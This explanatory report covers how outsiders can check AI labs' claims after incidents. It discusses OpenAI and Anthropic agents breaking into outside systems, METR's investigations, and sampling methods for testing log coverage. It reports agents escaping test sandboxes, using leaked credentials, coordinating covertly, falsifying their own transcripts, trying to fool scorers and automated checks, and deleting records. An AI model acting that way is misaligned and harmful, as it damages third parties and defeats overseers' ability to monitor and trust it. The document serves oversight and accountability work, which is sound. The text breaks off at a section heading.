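# Independent verification of AI lab claims during a safety incident

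## What a lab claims after an incident, and what checking it takes

Independent verification of an AI incident means that someone outside a frontier lab checks what the lab has said about a dangerous or unauthorised act by one of its models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. An incident claim is a lab's public statement about whether an incident happened, or about its extent, cause, harm or containment. A verifier is the person or body that checks the claim and reports the result.

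Between May and September 2026, AI systems being trained or tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that evaluates models) got into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), by two Georgetown University researchers, lists these and related events in a table of sixteen entries. For at least half of the entries, the only source is the company that built the model.

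### Agents, transcripts and unreleased models

The systems involved were agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Ordinary software called scaffolding passes the commands to the tools and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that an incident can begin in the model, the tools or the scaffolding. For instance, an agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding never showed it all the error messages.

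A transcript is the stored record of one agent run. It includes the agent's actions, their results and often its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks. They also cite evidence that penalising such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide the behaviour, so a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is only limited evidence that there was none.

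Some of the models that matter most here are internal-only, meaning the lab uses or tests them itself and has not released them, so nobody outside can buy access and try to reproduce what happened. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal-only prototype never intended for release was the main driver of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

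### What counts as a serious incident

Official definitions of an AI incident differ, mostly on whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that harm health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" also requires actual harm, and must be reported within two, ten or fifteen days, depending on its type. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, names four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE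 Act adopts the same definition.

California's legislators chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly analysis lists a change to the bill that limited certain categories to events with actual harm. By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that three of the four triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, require no harm. One of those three is losing control of a model.

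If an agent broke into a company's servers but damaged nothing, the lab could truthfully say that it had no critical safety incident under Californian law. A broader definition works better for verification. A serious model incident is an event in which a model, without authorisation, enters systems or affects people outside its task, or defeats the controls its lab placed on it. The definition doesn't require harm, because whether any occurred is one of the things a verifier has to find out.

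### Six claims in one statement

Take an invented case. A lab called Larkfield leaves an internal-only agent working on hacking exercises over a weekend. The agent should have no internet connection, but one firewall setting is wrong. It gets out, finds a password that somebody left in a public code repository, and logs into a server at a small web-hosting firm. The firm notices on Monday. On Thursday Larkfield publishes six sentences:

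> During a test, one of our models entered a single server at another company for forty minutes. The cause was a misconfigured firewall. The model took no customer data. We have shut the model down and closed the access. No other model of ours has done anything similar.

The easiest claim to check is that a Larkfield model got in, because two parties hold records of the login. The transcript should contain the login command, and the hosting firm's log should show a login at the same moment, with the same password, from an address that Larkfield controls. A log that shows an unrelated address would refute the claim, or at least suggest a second intruder. It is harder to know whose records to compare. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR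 urges independent root-cause investigations*.

A lab that says its agent reached "one server, for forty minutes" is also claiming that the agent touched nothing else. To check this, a verifier would want records of the test machines' outgoing traffic, transcripts of the other runs that weekend, and any sign that the same password was used elsewhere. A single login at a second firm would refute the claim, but confirming it depends on coverage, the share of the relevant activity that is present in the data the verifier received. A lab can miss incidents even when it searches its own files. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude models had reached real systems in three incidents, and a later review found a fourth that the company's first scan of transcripts had missed.

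The firewall explains how the agent could get out, but not why it then used a stranger's password. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system (training data, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding), in the context (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and in the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, details of the tools, and access to the system and its documentation. The most telling evidence comes from running the agent again in a simulated copy of the environment, with a plain notice that the server belongs to an outsider. If it still logs in, Larkfield's explanation is incomplete. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, for the UK AI Security Institute, after one of the Institute's own tests went wrong.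 They varied what the model knew and checked whether it still attacked.

Explanations are also the part of a lab's account most likely to change. In its July report, Anthropic treated its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (roughly, of the model's values), partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased, but nobody revised the finding that Claude had taken the actions. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's table, confidence that an AI agent acted is high in thirteen of the sixteen entries, while confidence in the stated reason is high in only one, an academic experiment on pricing.

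The hosting firm is better placed than Larkfield to check whether the agent took customer data. The transcript should list what the agent downloaded, but the firm's database logs are a better record of what it read, and the firm knows which files held customers' names. A customer record among the agent's saved files would refute the claim that it took no customer data. If the firm kept no such logs and the transcript is incomplete, Larkfield can honestly say only that it found no sign of theft.

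To confirm a lab's claim that the incident is over, a verifier would test that the password no longer works, search the server for anything the agent left behind, and watch the logs for some weeks. A new connection would refute the claim. Stopping one agent may achieve little if others can pick up its work. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's agents rebuilt a shared message board four days after a reset erased it.

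### Why a denial is harder to check

Larkfield's last sentence is a denial that gives no date, place or victim. A verifier can use the details in an admission to decide where to look, but a denial covers every run of every model. To confirm a denial, the verifier must show that a search would have found such an event if there had been one. That takes near-complete coverage, log integrity (nobody has changed or deleted the records since the system wrote them) and a search method that can detect the behaviour. If the verifier finds nothing in a sample of transcripts, they need statistics to judge how strongly that supports the denial. A single counterexample refutes the denial, but outsiders will rarely come across one if an internal-only model misbehaved entirely inside the lab's own network.

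A lab that admits a break-in is also speaking against its own interest, which is some reason to believe it, though it can still admit something small to hide something larger. A denial is weaker evidence, because a lab hiding a break-in would publish the same denial as a lab that never had one.

A lab can also deny a problem in good faith because it never noticed it, so a denial is only about as reliable as the lab's monitoring. A letter to OpenAI that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released in September asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. If a reporter had asked about such messages before OpenAI found them, the company would sincerely have denied them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

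### Four tests of a verifier

A verifier needs independence, access, competence and speed. It is independent if it loses no money, future access or permission to publish by contradicting the lab. It has access if it can see the records behind the lab's claim. It is competent if it can interpret those records, which for incidents involving AI agents requires knowledge of both computer intrusions and model training. It is fast enough if its findings arrive while victims, customers and governments can still act on them.

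These are in tension, especially independence and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of labs, says that meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information, but that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses it. The contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which cover testing before a model's release, illustrate how. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval to publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the assessor produced by using them. Under the same terms, most of what a verifier learned by running the Larkfield agent would be confidential, and Larkfield would decide how much of it to make public. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors, regardless of their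 results, and some decline.

A verifier that keeps its distance from the lab has less access to evidence, which limits what it can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) compares three parties investigating the same hypothetical incident. The model's provider has the weights and training data, the firm that deployed the model has only logs, and an outside regulator or response team has only inputs and outputs. They can therefore support different conclusions about what happened.

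A more thorough investigation takes longer. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early investigations to release basic facts sooner. The hosting firm in the Larkfield case wants to know by Friday whether to warn its customers.

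Few organisations have the skills to check a lab's claims, and this scarcity makes the checks less independent. On 26 June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, before the model's release. Within weeks agents running on the model had joined the Hugging Face attack. METR staff were among the investigators, and few others could have done the work. An organisation that has already assessed a model has an earlier judgement to defend, though no evidence suggests that this biased the METR staff's findings.

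### Checking the lab's analysis or making a new one

"Verified" can describe two quite different kinds of work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls them confirmation and robustness assessments. In a confirmation assessment, the assessor examines the developer's own analysis and may repeat its tests, review its methods, or check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses its own methods. The Forum was describing tests of models' capabilities and safeguards, but the distinction also applies to incidents.

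At Larkfield, confirmation would mean taking the lab's timeline and search results, rerunning the search, and checking whether the results support the lab's "one server" claim. This could expose a misread log or a conclusion the data don't support, but it would not find a run that Larkfield had left out of the search. Frontier Model Forum similarly concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that documents describe the intended design rather than the system in operation. A robustness assessment would start from the raw transcripts and traffic records with a new search. It can find what the lab missed, but it usually needs more time and hands-on access, and its quality depends heavily on who does it.

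Reviewing a lab's experiments, rather than rerunning them, is sometimes the only practical way to check its claims. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the methods and results of its experiments on how far a malicious user could retrain its open model gpt-oss, because few organisations outside the labs have the infrastructure to run such experiments.

Outside investigators can analyze an incident without checking the lab's own account of it. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, separately examined what the agents had done, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. Readers told that outsiders "investigated" an incident should ask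 which of the lab's claims those outsiders tested.

### Cotra's objection

Cotra (2026), one of those investigators, doubts that verification is the right aim at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay of 25 September, she argues that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Their statements about the danger of losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on a lab's alignment tests may show only that the model learned to pass them in training. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the hard scientific questions for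 themselves.

She objects to general claims about risk, but much of what a lab says after an incident is more specific. The lab might say that an agent entered a particular server for forty minutes and copied no customer files, or that a password no longer works. Both claims are either true or false, and records exist that bear on the first. Some claims about cause can also be checked, since a verifier can inspect a firewall setting. But her objection applies directly to the claim that "the model was confused rather than malicious", and to any assurance that such an incident will not happen again.

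Whether a verifier can test a denial depends on its wording. "No other model of ours has done anything similar" is too vague to test. Larkfield could instead say that it had searched every transcript from runs with internet access between two dates, using a stated method, and found no login to a machine outside an approved list. A verifier could test that narrower claim. For claims that remain vague, Cotra seems right that published evidence is worth more than a verdict, though she concedes that redactions and limited staff will leave the published evidence incomplete. Her own team described its methods in the Hugging Face case but did not release its prompts or code.

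### Who could do the checking

The candidates for checking a lab's claims differ mainly in what they can already see. Evaluation nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research specialise in how models behave, and security firms such as CrowdStrike in how intruders move through a network. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already work with labs on testing. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a lab for weeks or months under agreed terms of access, starts with some knowledge of its systems. For example, METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and at OpenAI, in which its staff probed the labs' internal monitoring for weaknesses. Academics can bring independence and new methods, but seldom have a lab's private records. Victims can read their own server logs without the lab's permission. Regulators receive reports by law. Under SB 53,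 as reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public.

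## Investigations by invitation: the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

Outsiders can see a lab's private records most quickly when the lab agrees to show them the records. OpenAI invited METR in at the end of July 2026, and Anthropic announced an agreement with METR in September. Both labs had already begun to explain an incident in public, so they had their own accounts to defend while they negotiated who could see what.

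### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another messages in a shared software store on OpenAI's network. From 8 July they exploited a weakness in that store to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to break into part of the company's live infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on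 20 July, and disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

### What OpenAI and METR agreed

Two days after that disclosure, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying that the company was still investigating. On 24 July OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and a technical report to follow. It gave no timeline (Fortune, 2026). METR published its proposal for independent incident investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR.

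They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI intended to release them; what instructions the agents had received; what the agents did, and in what order; what reasoning they gave; whether they concealed their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the nature of the benchmark contributed. Wijk and colleagues write that the first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and that OpenAI asked for the last one. A lab has an obvious interest in that question, since a faulty test is less embarrassing than a faulty model, but it was still worth asking. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

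METR had also proposed three topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI chose the dates the team would study, 26 June to 13 July. It told the team that a model had first gained administrator control of the software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The team had no remit to check the first claim. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both supported the second. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the team studied a single week.

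The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, though they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They also could not run the internal-only model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the team estimated was worth about $400,000. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), far more than three people could read, so the team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol left a large amount of data out of an early draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the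 agent it was reviewing. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team noticed no case of Sol lying to them but was not confident that they would have caught one.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal-only model. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well, and the team made edits in response. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

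### How more data changed the report

The two-day visit was too short. The team began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but most of this material arrived too late to use on that visit. In the draft they sent to OpenAI on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

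On 3 August the team told OpenAI that it could either supply a much broader set of data or have them go ahead with what they had, provided the report stated its limits clearly. OpenAI chose the second, faster option, saying that it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct the complete data. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to work on the same 285 or so transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. When the team tried to trace a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

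It invited the team back a third time, on 15 and 16 August, and provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule: include any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. Together with the earlier batch, the team now had about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimated covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The new data changed the report's findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. A new search found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from what happened. All the cases the team found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

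The wider set also allowed the team to settle how organised the agents had been, which they were still very unsure about after the second visit. Once they could see who had written and read each message, they reconstructed large joint projects involving hundreds of agents. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that had issued hundreds of assignments to the others. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the projects.

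If METR had published its 7 August draft, the report would have come out nineteen days sooner, but it would have been based on less than a third of the activity and contained nothing about successful falsification. The report improved because the team kept measuring what was missing and OpenAI was willing to invite them back.

### What the team found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the internal-only model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

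According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected Fortune's report, which had described the attack on 22 July as a plot to steal the answers to the test. The team said that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers themselves within hours of setting up the board, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong route. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

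Hugging Face's server logs could not have established this, because they would show what the intruders took but not why they wanted it. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, instead emphasized that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent could look for solutions and for clues about the scorer in the same place. But METR's team could not comment on the difference because they had not seen OpenAI's text.

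The agents' chains of thought are also evidence of whether they understood what they were doing. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few raised ethical doubts. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to a private dataset, but such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

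The finding on concealment is more reassuring but less certain. The agents often tried to get past automated checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, but the team found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends on Sol's reading of the transcripts and on the agents having written down what they intended, and that the searches could easily miss a handful of serious cases.

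### Forty-four days

The agreement came 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and publication came after 44.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Last meaningful attack on Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity | 6 |
| 21 July | OpenAI first discloses its models' role | 8 |
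| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree terms | 16 |
| 1 August | The team submits its first draft | 19 |
| 16 August | The team's last day at OpenAI | 34 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | 44 |

The team was at OpenAI for only six of the 28 days between agreement and publication. Much of the rest went on drafting and waiting for the company's comments, which took five days for the 7 August draft and three for the 21 August version. A faster inquiry would therefore have needed deadlines for both the lab and the investigators.

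The delay mattered more to some readers than to others. Hugging Face needed to know within hours which credentials to replace, and it learned that directly from OpenAI. Other labs and lawmakers could still use a report in late August. But by then OpenAI had described the incident on its blog and at Black Hat, a large security conference. For 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, everything the public knew about events inside its network came from the company itself.

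### What the team did not verify

By agreement, the team did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. The team also did not set out to confirm any claim in OpenAI's technical report or its Black Hat talk. OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report and drew on the team's work in its own report.

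This makes the METR report an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but not a verification of OpenAI's account, because nobody tested OpenAI's claims about the incident one by one. The transcripts support OpenAI's claims that two models took part, that the internal-only one did most of the work, and that the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. The team did not examine OpenAI's statements that the incident had no impact on its customers' data and that the intruders copied four private repositories. The report repeats OpenAI's assurance that the main model was never meant for release, and attributes it to OpenAI. The team thought OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but did not test this.

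The most important omission is what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, which OpenAI's report describes fairly candidly. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Responders took the store offline, and OpenAI added restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

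These admissions are credible, but the list may be incomplete, and a lab has the most reason to leave something out here. METR's team did not investigate this, or what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Any agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI assembled the data for both and drew on METR's findings in its own report. An error in how OpenAI collected the transcripts could appear in both.

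CrowdStrike's role was closer to verification. OpenAI brought in the firm to validate key findings, but does not say which ones, what records CrowdStrike used, or whether it disagreed with anything. CrowdStrike might have confirmed that customers' data was safe, or only the route the agents took out of the test environment. The firm also helped plan the repairs, which is normal for a security firm after a break-in but makes it an adviser to OpenAI as well as a check on it.

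### The critics and METR's answer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read both reports as they came out. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's report disappointed him because it left most of the questions he cared about unanswered and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing.

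Other critics praised the investigators but attacked the terms. They argued that three people and six days were too few for an incident of this size, and that the agreed dates and questions kept the team away from the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Some objected to using Sol to investigate agents that ran partly on Sol, because the method would fail if the models really were colluding, which is when it would matter most. The harshest critics refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR again if it disliked the result.

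METR concedes much of the last point. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR had made a similar admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where it wrote that its relationships with companies had influenced how it designed that exercise, including a "silent exit" option for the participants.

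The pressure seems unlikely to have produced a whitewash, since the report contains a great deal that embarrasses OpenAI and an unusually frank account of its own weaknesses. Smaller distortions are harder to rule out because readers cannot compare the drafts. The scope, agreed before writing began, probably mattered more than any softening of the wording, because it limited the team to examining the agents' conduct and excluded the conduct of OpenAI's staff.

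METR argues in its defence that the exercise set a strong precedent and that bringing in outsiders early is valuable even on imperfect terms. That is hard to dispute, since the likely alternative in July was a report by OpenAI alone. The team chose its own methods, took no fee and published the restrictions it worked under. But it did not fully meet the test of independence, because METR could have lost future access by contradicting the lab, and its own footnote shows that the investigators were thinking about this.

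### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, the day after OpenAI and METR reached their agreement. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, described an independent review by METR only as a plan. The signed agreement appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, 41 days after the first disclosure.

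The agreement covers four incidents, all from hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal-only research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

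Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. The prospect of an outside inquiry therefore led the lab to correct its account before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and says it found no other case of similar or greater severity.

On paper, METR has much better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. The initial period is eight weeks instead of two days, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which lets it look for wider patterns that the OpenAI agreement excluded. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. According to *When AI crosses the line*, an article about the planned review on a legal-technology site, METR would also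 be able to run the models.

Anthropic's own experiments show how much that last term can matter. Its researchers reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked at about the same rate. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Someone who had read only the transcript might well have accepted the model's explanation, as Anthropic did in July.

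Transcripts can also make a model look more responsible than it is. The internal-only research model looked fairly responsible because it stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. At OpenAI, METR's team could not run this test on the model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, so the team's conclusions about the attackers' motives rest heavily on what the agents happened to write.

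The agreement, as Anthropic described it in September, does not cover the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would assess that incident itself. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company judged the behaviour severe because the model had used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Institute has also published its own investigation, so there are two accounts of the incident, one from the model's developer and one from the organisation that ran the test.

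The eight weeks from the 9 September announcement ended on 4 November. By 5 December, 87 days after the announcement, METR did not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. Without those findings, Anthropic's account is still the main source for what its models did. The OpenAI investigation had taken 28 days from agreement to publication. The longer wait is not evidence of a dispute, since the Anthropic inquiry is broader and Anthropic had offered more time.

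METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, which readers could easily mistake for the incident inquiry. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which they assessed part of a company document without seeing anything beyond it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting to give a METR team employee-like access for continuing risk assessment.

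METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of the lab's research, gives the fullest indication of how publication might work. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. The paragraph announcing the incident inquiry describes METR's access but not who decides what METR may publish. Under the November terms, METR could tell the public whether it agreed with Anthropic about the four incidents, but much of its evidence would stay confidential.

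## What logs and transcripts can prove

METR's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic both start from records that the lab made, stored and handed over. The worst run may be missing from those records, or the records may have been altered. A check for one problem can miss the other, so coverage and log integrity need separate tests.

### Tracing messages to their authors

To measure coverage, a verifier needs a second list of the events that the transcripts should contain. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' message board could serve as that list. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from those agents posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out pieces of files. They had an AI model search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the exact command that wrote each message. The model found the command for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the command, mostly because the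 stored transcript stopped too early or the agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history. It found no author for the remaining message.

Suppose the search had found all 100. If a share p of the board's messages came from agents missing from the dataset, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is (1 − p)^100. At p = 3%, that chance is just under 5%. The verifier could then say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3% of the messages came from missing agents. For a random sample of n messages with none from missing agents, the upper limit is about 3/n.

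In the actual sample, one author out of 100 was missing, which raises the bound to about 4.7%. Seven commands were missing, so up to about 13% of the activity on the board could be absent from the transcripts. The team estimates that its agents wrote "well over 95%" of the messages and that the transcripts hold a bit over 90% of the activity. Those are fair best guesses, but a sample of 100 can't rule out somewhat lower figures. A separate calculation, based on how long the resets lasted, suggested that they had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with those estimates.

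This arithmetic works only if the verifier draws the sample at random from a complete list. If Larkfield picked the 100 messages, it could pick ones it knew were traceable. If it had deleted a run from both the transcripts and the list, no sample would reveal the deletion.

The message board was a good but incomplete list to sample from. OpenAI estimated that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents passed through the software store. The team found this estimate plausible but did not check it closely. Agents also exchanged some files on outside services. The sample was drawn from messages rather than agents, so it would almost certainly miss an agent that posted only once among some 63,000 messages, and it could not include one that never posted. Most incidents will have no message board. The records of the system that assigns computers to jobs might be a better list,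 because that system logs every run for reasons unrelated to safety.

The same test had exposed the weakness of the first, keyword-selected dataset. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the team could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched harder and found six.

A keyword search returns the runs that the person searching already expects to matter. This is a sensible way to find examples, but the results can't show how common a behaviour was, because runs without the keywords had no chance of selection. The later set also came from a keyword search, but the keyword was the message board's address, so it defined the group under study, and the team could check the result against the board itself.

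### How many runs support a denial

When a lab denies a behaviour, it claims that a search would find no examples. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, and a verifier examines n runs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one example is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000, a verifier who examines 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of finding an example. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 runs.

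That assumes the search tool recognises every example. If it misses half of them, the verifier needs about 60,000 runs for the same confidence. A miss rate that high is realistic, since the team's first attempt at tracing found only half of the authors that OpenAI later found in the same transcripts. The lab has good reason to correct tracing errors like these, because missed authors make coverage look worse than it is. But a missed break-in makes the lab's denial look stronger than it is, so nobody inside the lab has much reason to complain.

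A verifier should measure the miss rate before relying on a clean result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an AI tool that looks for cheating in its tests by running it on cases that people had already found by hand. AISI's researchers treat the tool's counts as lower bounds because it may still miss some cases. This check probably understates the miss rate, since the cases people find by hand tend to be the easy ones. False alarms also add work. In a sample of 60,000 runs, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs would give the verifier about 600 to read by hand.

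Random sampling suits claims about how common a behaviour is, but it is nearly useless for finding an event that happened once. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained four bad runs, a verifier would have to examine more than half of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To support a claim that something never happened, a lab has to search every transcript. The verifier can help most by testing that search, for instance by planting known cases and counting how many it finds. Even a full search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first scan showed.

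The result also applies only to the runs on the list. A verifier can learn little about one month from a sample of the previous month's runs if the lab has changed the model, the task or the network in between. The agents at OpenAI also influenced one another, so hundreds of them had joined an attack by the afternoon of 11 July that barely existed on 10 July.

### Sealing the record

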